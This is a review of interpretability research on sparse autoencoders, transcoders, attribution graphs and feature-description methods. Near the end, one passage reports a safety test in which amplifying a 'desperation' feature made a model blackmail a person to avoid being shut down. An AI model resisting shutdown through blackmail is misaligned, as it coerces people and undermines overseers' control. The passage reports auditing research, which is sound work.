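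*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses an imaginary network that represents three colors and three shapes to show how a sparsity penalty can favor features that combine simpler ones. A dictionary with six features, one for each color and shape, uses two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the nine-feature dictionary, although the network has only six basic features. A "blue square" feature is a narrower version of both "blue" and "square", so combining features in this way could give a feature several parents.

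The paper tests whether dictionaries contain canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Its completeness test adds features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for a layer of GPT-2 Small. Some added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated features already there. Replacing the small dictionary's corresponding features with these fixed the problem.

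In GPT-2, features from a larger dictionary tended to add something new when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their closest match in the smaller dictionary. An interpreter can use the same test before calling a feature a narrower version of another, since a feature with no close match has no parent in the smaller dictionary. Some features in the larger dictionaries matched several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" feature would match "blue" and "square".

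A second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, decomposed a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that the Einstein feature is not a basic unit. The parts may not be basic either, since someone also had to choose the second SAE's size and sparsity. The paper recommends trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

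### Dictionaries from different random starting points

Dictionaries of the same size also differ if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty on total activity were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of features active, even at the same sparsity. The paper concludes that a dictionary is a useful way to break down the activations, not a list of the features the network really uses.

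*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would appear in another dictionary trained from a different starting point. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

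However, groups of these unstable features covered the same few dimensions in each dictionary and only divided them up differently, so the features were not just noise. For example, one dictionary might cover a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might use 60°, 180° and 300°. The two sets have no direction in common but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial model with known features, where SAEs recovered the right subspace without recovering the individual features in it.

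The hierarchies in Grandien and colleagues' study were also consistent in size. The standard SAE's hierarchy averaged 2,120 features across three starting points, with a standard deviation of 42. However, hierarchies of the same size can contain different families.

Before calling a feature a narrower version of another feature, P, an interpreter can train a second dictionary and check whether both features reappear. If they do, the relation is probably not an accident of one training run. If only P reappears, the interpreter may do better to describe the whole group of narrow features that share the missing feature's dimensions.

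## Attribution graphs and interventions on a feature's neighbors

An attribution graph shows a feature's links on a single prompt, whereas the feature's virtual weights and its place in a hierarchy stay the same across texts. Researchers can test the links by changing a feature inside the network and measuring the effect on its neighbors.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start from the copy of the language model in which cross-layer transcoder features replace the MLPs. This copy predicts the same next token as the original only about half the time, so they correct it for the prompt they want to study. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. They also record which tokens each attention head attended to and the normalization factors that rescale the vectors inside the model, and treat both as constants.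 The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which follows the same procedure, notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that a feature's score has to pass. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features (each at a particular token position), the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t*, and the target's total score, are

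$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad\qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activity adds to the target's score. If both features are at the same token position, $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight plus anything that attention carries. If they are at different positions, it is only what attention carries. Within the corrected copy, a feature's score is the sum of its incoming edges, so we can calculate exactly what excited it on this prompt.

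In the invented network, the input "#" gives X and Z an activity of 2 each, and the graph has five edges:

| Edge | Source activity | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "#" to X | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| X to Z | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| X to "00FF00" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Z to "00FF00" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Z to "green" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Y is inactive on "#", so it doesn't appear.

A real graph is much larger. With roughly a hundred active features at each token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output, counting every route. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "00FF00" gets ¾ of its input from X and ¼ from Z, and Z gets all of its input from X. X's influence on "00FF00" is therefore ¾ + ¼ × 1 = 1, and Z's is ¼. For a whole graph, with the rescaled edges in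 a matrix $M$, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where each further power covers routes that are one step longer.

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues measure the explained part with a completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph and not from errors. The table shows what happened at four settings for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group":

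| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose the default pruning setting by hand and call it arbitrary. A feature's list of neighbors depends on this setting, so a description taken from a pruned graph should include it.

### An acronym, and one feature without its label

For the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word excite features at the end of the prompt that promote the word's first letter in its place in the acronym. The researchers give these features labels such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These features lead to others labeled "say DA_"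 and "say DAG", and then to the output. Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or inside one that begins with N. The word "National" has little influence. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly on attention, which the graph holds constant.

The "say _A" group consists of one feature. Without its label, call it M. The graph supports this description:

- M receives input from features on the token "Analytics".
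- M excites a group of features that also depend on "Digital".
- That group helps to promote the output "DAG".

No other group in the researchers' simplified diagram fits all three claims, so the description identifies M. A reader can also infer that M probably supplies the second letter of "DAG", because "Analytics" begins with A. This matches M's label, "say _A".

The edges are also consistent with M responding to the word "Analytics" itself, or to any word about data. An interpreter could replace "Analytics" with "Arts" and check whether M still fires. Ameisen and colleagues could also look at the passages that activate a feature in general text and the tokens it promotes, neither of which is in the graph. A label based on that evidence is a claim about other texts, while M's edges describe only this one.

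### Labeling by connections

A feature's connections are most useful when its examples suggest a topic but not a role. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Their incoming edges came from features for words that rhyme with "it", and their outgoing edges led to "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. These edges suggest that the model uses the features to plan the last word, a role that a label like "rabbit" would omit.

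The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature found in another poem. They intervened at each token in turn, and the final word's probability changed only when they intervened at the line break. In general text, the "green" feature fires on the word "green" in various contexts, including misspellings. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the words.

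### Supernodes

Several features often play the same role on a prompt, as the three "Digital" features do in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues treat such a group as one unit, called a supernode. They group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. The members should generally push later nodes in the same direction.

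Under Lewis's strict rule, a description that fits three features refers to none of them. A supernode avoids this problem by grouping the three so that they fill the role together. It can even include a feature with no coherent label. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the researchers include a feature that fires on both Jordan's name and "synergy", because only its response to the name matters on this prompt.

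This grouping depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by decoder vector and by edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

The features that fill a role also change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In larger dictionaries, each feature was active on fewer of the prompts. The description "the feature that makes the model say 'during'" therefore doesn't identify a single feature.

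### Testing a claimed neighbor

To test a link, the researchers change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually multiply the activity by −1 or a more negative number, because setting it to zero often has too little effect. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so they apply the change across a chosen range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, and let the later layers respond. They keep attention frozen throughout.

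Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. If researchers suppress A with this procedure, B will almost certainly fall, because the test repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. The effects on C and the token depend on how the original model's later layers respond, so they can differ from what the graph shows. To test a claim about a direct neighbor, an interpreter therefore has to look at least one step beyond it. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

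Given the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit through the "_6 + _9" feature and the sum's rough size along a separate path. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

Suppressing the 9 made the model answer 91. If it had added the remaining 6 to itself, it would have answered 92. So doubling the remaining digit doesn't explain both results, though it would explain the last digit of 8 when the 6 is suppressed.

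Both results support the claim about neighbors, because in both the last digit changed and the first digit stayed the same. The doubling explanation was right once in two attempts, which could easily be luck, and the researchers warn against relying on it. The graph gives no basis for predicting the new digit either, because it describes the network near its state on this prompt, and reversing a feature's activity moves the network far from that state.

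Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model still represented the sum's approximate size but not its last digit.

A stricter test replaces one feature with another that has the same role. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". In a second graph, for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", features for California have the same role as the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the first prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".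 Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found similar results for this task in a different model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, using its neurons instead of a dictionary (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). The intermediate step is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

These are selected cases. To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the predicted influence is a good guide to the measured effect, but the order is often wrong. An intervention at the standard strength can also miss a real link. Reversing M barely changed the acronym, but multiplying its activity by −5 did change it. One reason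 is that M is the only feature in its group, while "say D_" has six.

### Neighbors missing from the graph

An error node sends input to other nodes but receives none and has no interpretation. If a feature gets most of its score from error nodes, its description will omit most of what excites it. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the refusal features were active.

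Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. For example, the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the "can't answer" features because features for known people have switched them off. Comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", revealed the "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the findings cover only a small part of what the model does.

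### Adding attention

The largest gap in the first graphs is that they don't explain attention. They freeze attention patterns, so they show what a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. In one prompt, a narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the text ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The original graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links "Sally" features directly to the output "Sally". This link is correct but doesn't explain why the model chose that word out of the whole passage.

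Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. A head scores a pair of tokens by how well the query of one matches the key of the other, and the researchers break down the residual-stream vectors behind both into features. Leaving out the terms for constant offsets and errors, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\; \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

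Here *i* runs over the features on the attending token, *j* runs over the features on the token it might attend to, and *a* and *v* are the features' activations and directions. $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix. Each term is the amount that the match between one pair of features contributed to the score.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads match on names in general and, more specifically, on the names of aunts or uncles. The "Sally" token carries the aunt-or-uncle name feature because other heads have copied information from the "Aunt" before it. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from what the relevant heads could match on, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to remove it in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because later heads make up for ones that stop attending.

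In another case, the listed neighbors alone would have been misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph for "Yes" has a feature for plausible properties, and the graph for "No" has a feature for statements that don't fit. Both features receive strong input from broadly similar features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color matches, and another set does so when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one, only in the inputs that determine where these heads attend, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A relational description of the plausible-properties feature would have to include this match between the color and the banana as well as the feature's inputs.

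One drawback of the extension is that the number of routes through attention grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 16 heads per layer, a route can pass through any head or skip the layer, so crossing five layers gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE at every layer and linking only adjacent layers. The links through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only close to the input being studied. The method also explains the attention score for each pair of tokens separately. How much a head attends to one token depends on the scores of the others too, and finding out why it attended less to those still takes manual inspection.

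Other groups replace attention with sparse, interpretable units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined such units, called Lorsa heads, with transcoders in a two-layer model and traced how the model repeats an earlier pattern, but the model was too limited to show much else. By 2026, a team at Fudan University had built the same kind of graph for Qwen3-1.7B, a larger open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate these graphs and lists, for each attention unit, the pairs of features that contribute most to where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes how to calculate how much of an attention score the identified features leave unexplained, which is the counterpart of an error node.

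### Whether the links belong to the model

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs through different intermediate steps than the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from two kinds of transcoder for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop that appears in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features excite a Denmark feature and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in later layers. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph gives the Copenhagen features the wrong neighbors. Cross-layer transcoders made this kind of error in the toy model described earlier, where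 they learned to skip intermediate steps.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the corrected copy and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement declined from layer to layer after that. Links to features a few layers away are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

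Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders for open models. Some of the transcoders' features closely copy a single neuron, reading from and writing to almost the same directions as that neuron. These "neuron features" are a small part of most dictionaries but account for about half of all feature activity in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one.

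Most of the neuron features also reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with only about 2,200 of the roughly 24,000 others. The other features were also a much worse match for the original MLP's Jacobian, which measures its sensitivity to small changes in input.

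If this holds generally, neighbors that copy neurons are the safest items in a relational description, because an interpreter can locate the same neuron in the original network without a dictionary. The neuron still needs a label. Neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features when they are highly active, but they respond to several unrelated things at lower activity. The finding is least useful for features in early layers, where few copy a neuron.

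There are reasons to keep using transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, while the best neuron almost never did. They also found that the share of neuron features depends on a transcoder's size and training, so the share in Anthropic's 30-million-feature dictionary could be different.

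Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be as compact as circuits built from SAE features. On a subject-verb agreement task, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Graphs made of neurons also avoid the reconstruction errors and feature absorption of a learned dictionary.

### What one prompt leaves out

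In the invented network, Z's only incoming neighbor is X on "#" and Y on "grass". From either graph alone, Z would seem to respond to only one input, when it responds to both. The virtual weights show both links but not which one was active on a given text.

The "Digital" features raise the opposite problem. An interpreter who saw only the acronym graph could take them for duplicates, but other prompts would show that they differ. The feature for "Michael Jordan" and "synergy" would presumably have different neighbors in a text about corporate mergers. Kamath and colleagues make the same point about attention heads. They label heads by their role on the prompt but don't expect them to play only that role elsewhere.

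An interpreter can average a feature's links over many prompts. Expected residual attribution does roughly this for links within a single token position, but it omits what attention carries between tokens. Averaging also mixes a feature's distinct roles. If a feature usually detects a word but serves as a plan for a rhyme in one text in a thousand, its average neighbors will be those of an ordinary word detector. Listing the neighbors separately for each kind of prompt would show both roles. If the feature has no label, though, an interpreter can choose those prompts only from passages on which the feature is already known to fire.

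## Trials of whether neighbors improve a feature's description

One way to test a feature's description is to see whether someone can use it to predict what the feature will do. Researchers have compared descriptions with and without the feature's neighbors (output tokens, earlier features or later features).

### Two features for "green"

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two cross-layer transcoder features that look alike by the usual evidence. Both fire on the word "green" and in computer code that deals with the color, both promote tokens related to green, and they sit in similar middle layers. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass in one word, both features fired on the same token of the question, so both seemed to contribute to the answer, "Green". But inhibiting Feature B changed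 the answer to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A left it the same.

The researchers then ranked each feature's connections to later features by TWERA, which rescales virtual weights by co-activation. Feature A connects to features that predict the next digits of a hex color code and to features for code that sets a color, such as "success: #6dbe5b". Feature B connects to a wider range of features for naming colors in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

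If Feature A is mainly about hex codes, inhibiting it should change an answer that contains one. The researchers asked the model, "What is the hex value of green?" It answered 00FF00, but with Feature A inhibited it answered 0000FF, which is pure blue. This is stronger evidence than the grass question, because the researchers based the test on the feature's connections before anyone knew the result. But it is only one prompt, and it would help to know whether inhibiting Feature B leaves the hex answer unchanged.

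A feature's connections can also clarify what its examples mean. For a question about the color of a sapphire, Goel and colleagues compared three features that all seemed to be about blue. One leads to features for color channels in code, such as {R, G, B}. When they looked at its examples again, they saw that these concerned red, green and blue as a group. Another feature seems to be about color in general. Only the third consistently relates to naming blue, and the answer changed, from "blue" to "red", only when they inhibited that one.

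*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found similar mismatches in SAE features from another family of models, Google's Gemma 2. It compared the tokens each feature promotes with the text that activates the feature and with the text the model writes when the feature is amplified. Features whose promoted tokens matched only the activating text were poor at changing what the model wrote, even when they looked relevant to the intended topic.

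### Ten groups of look-alikes

To see whether the connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. The researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. They repeated this with the candidates in different orders, so that the correct one appeared in each position twice. The score is

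$$\text{normalized rank} = \frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

It is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last. Someone who ranked *n* candidates at random would put the correct one in each position equally often, for an average of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{r-1}{n-1} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)/2}{n-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Chance is therefore 0.5 for a group of any size. The last column of the table converts each score into an average position in a group of five, where chance is 3:

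| Information about each feature | Normalized rank | Position among five |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All of these | 0.355 | 2.4 |

The later features improved the ranking by 0.076, while the promoted tokens improved it by only 0.011. Even with all the information, the correct feature ranked well below first on average.

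The trial also used only ten groups. If Opus ranked each group at random but repeated the same ranking every time, the average over ten groups would typically differ from the chance score of 0.5 by about 0.12. The best score is 0.145 below chance, so it could be luck. The comparison between conditions is somewhat more reliable, because all four used the same groups and an unusually easy group would lower all four scores. Repeating the rankings in different orders removes the effect of position but does not add groups. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and their team asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

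The groups were also chosen because their examples and promoted tokens looked alike, which puts those two kinds of evidence at a disadvantage. For features in general, examples might predict steering better than 0.457, and later features might add less. The trial also doesn't separate TWERA's two ingredients, coactivation and weights, so a list of the later features most often active together with the candidate might have done as well. Another useful comparison would be the Jacobian lens, which estimates a feature's effect on output tokens through all the later layers without requiring anyone to interpret the features in between.

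Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test. An AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could use blackmail to save itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do so. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. That feature was also the only one of these that caused the model to blackmail when amplified. An auditor could use connections to decide which feature to test first, but would still have to confirm the choice by intervening on the feature.

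### Descriptions from a feature's effect on the output

Output tokens are the easiest neighbors to use because they already have names. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for a description:

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj uses the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's output scores.
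- TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random texts, and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

They gave the evidence to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a description in ordinary language. They also tried giving the model all three kinds of evidence at once and, separately, joining the three finished descriptions.

The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, another model used a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and collected the text the model wrote, then did the same for two random features. A judge read the description and picked the matching set of texts out of the three, so chance accuracy is 33%.

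The table shows the percentage of SAE features whose descriptions passed. The margins of error are about two to three points:

| Evidence | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream: input | Output | Gemma-2-2B, MLP: input | Output | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
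| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All evidence at once | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| Three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

For Gemma's MLP features, descriptions written from examples were hardly better than chance at identifying the feature's effect on the output. Evidence from the output helped in Gemma, but not consistently in Llama, where TokenChange did about as well as MaxAct and VocabProj did worse. The best combination of methods beat any method alone on both tests in all three sets of features, but the best combination was different for each test.

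The promoted tokens also helped predict when a feature fires. In Gemma's residual stream, adding them to the examples raised the input score from 56.6% to 66.9%. Part of the gain may come from the longer description, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest makes it more likely that at least one test sentence will contain a word that activates the feature. Their input test also counts any difference in average activation as a pass, however small.

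The two kinds of evidence can also complement each other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the group's blog post about the paper, describes a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day", "month" and "year". Together, these suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "election year", which neither list would suggest alone. The researchers read the descriptions from examples and from promoted tokens for 100 features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41 cases and complementary in 23. In another 23 the promoted tokens indicated a broader concept, and in 13 there was no clear relation.

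Output tokens can also help find text that activates a feature with no known examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features from Gemma-2-2B, meaning features that never fired on a large collection of text, and built prompts from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange gave for each. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, one of these tokens placed after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. But each feature got about 1,600 prompts, and a control with randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the success came from the number of attempts.

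The method can only describe what tokens can express, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect it to have difficulty with features that track a token's position, for example. Liu and colleagues found that in early layers, the promoted tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, so they may only repeat the input evidence. Their system, DAFI, measures effects in texts where the feature already fires, instead of in random texts. It scored higher than TokenChange in all five layers they compared, with 20 features from each, but they had designed the score for DAFI.

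### Descriptions inherited from earlier features

Earlier features can help to describe what excites a feature. *Circuit Insights*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, presents two methods for doing this with transcoders. WeightLens works mainly from the weights, in three steps:

1. Find the input tokens that the feature's encoder vector matches unusually well.
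2. Find the earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them to the list.
3. Give the model each token alone, and keep only the tokens that make the feature fire.

In the invented network, Z has an input score of 0 for both tokens, so step 1 finds nothing. Step 2 finds X and Y, whose descriptions are "#" and "grass", and step 3 confirms that each token makes Z fire, so Z's description is "#, grass". WeightLens works from the first layer to the last so that it can use the descriptions of earlier features to describe later ones.

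The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature in layer 20 fires on forms of the word "all", but the tokens that best match its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of its strongest connections comes from a feature in layer 18 whose best-matching tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". These tokens describe the layer 20 feature correctly, unlike its own best matches.

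The third step can also remove a genuine neighbor. One feature in layer 3 fires on code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. A feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but none of these words activates the matplotlib feature by itself, so WeightLens drops them. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature, and the resulting description is only partly right.

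*Circuit Insights* compares WeightLens with the descriptions on Neuronpedia and with MaxAct\*, a refined method of the same kind, both of which use activating texts. It scores each description from 0 to 1 on four measures:

- Clarity: whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness: whether the feature fires more strongly on ordinary passages that fit the description than on others.
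- Purity: whether it fires only on passages that fit.
- Faithfulness: whether changing the feature's activity changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
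| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens descriptions were clearer but less complete, since many features also fired on text that the tokens did not cover. Adding promoted tokens made the descriptions less clear, unlike in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test. WeightLens, unlike their method, starts with a list of tokens known to activate the feature, so promoted tokens that don't activate it only dilute the list.

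WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features mostly depend on context, and descriptions made from activating texts were also poor for them. So WeightLens does best on features that are already fairly easy to describe.

### Sorting examples by what excites the feature

The second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It takes 100 texts that activate a feature and identifies which earlier tokens contributed through attention and which earlier features contributed directly. It hides the tokens that did not contribute and groups texts in which largely the same features and attention heads did. A language model then describes each group and combines the descriptions. This is one way to list a feature's neighbors separately for each kind of text.

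For example, a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on various words with no clear pattern. Hiding the irrelevant words with CircuitLens showed that the feature fires on things already mentioned in the text or marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". Another feature, in layer 21, fires on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly leads the model to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

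The table compares CircuitLens with the same baselines, again averaged over ten layers. The small collection of text has 24 million tokens and the large one has 2.3 billion:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, small collection | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens and WeightLens, small collection | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
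| CircuitLens, large collection | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The fairest comparison is between MaxAct\* and CircuitLens on the large collection, since both used the same text. CircuitLens scored much higher on clarity, somewhat higher on responsiveness and about the same on purity. With the small collection, it fell behind on responsiveness and purity. It is unclear from the scores whether the gain came from hiding words, grouping the texts or both.

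Faithfulness was close to zero for every method, including the baselines. *Circuit Insights* attributes this to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely changes the model's output much, and proposes testing groups of features instead. Until someone does, these scores are evidence that neighbors help predict when a feature fires, but not that they help predict how it affects the output.

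### Predicting an unnamed feature

All these trials test predictions about which texts activate a feature, which words it makes more likely, or whether inhibiting it changes an answer. People could already describe most of the features to some extent. Goel and colleagues' candidates had obvious topics, such as green or blue, but were hard to tell apart because several shared a topic. The later features they led to had readable topics too. A ranker that learns that one candidate leads to a feature for saying "green" can guess the answer to the grass question from that label alone. The list of later features would have been of little use with arbitrary numbers in place of their descriptions.

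WeightLens has the same dependence, since a feature can't inherit tokens from an earlier feature that has none. So does the automatic labeling of attribution graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group the features into supernodes. On 100 questions about capitals, the model found the intermediate step, such as Texas for Dallas, 97 times. It could do this because the features' descriptions already mentioned the right places.

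CircuitLens depends less on readable neighbors, because it groups texts by which earlier features were active and doesn't need descriptions of those features. But it then describes each group by the words that remain visible, so if those words have no common theme, it still can't describe the group. The dead features are the closest these trials come to features that nobody could describe, because there were no examples to read. Even for these, the evidence came from named tokens, and many were easy to interpret once the researchers found inputs that activated them.

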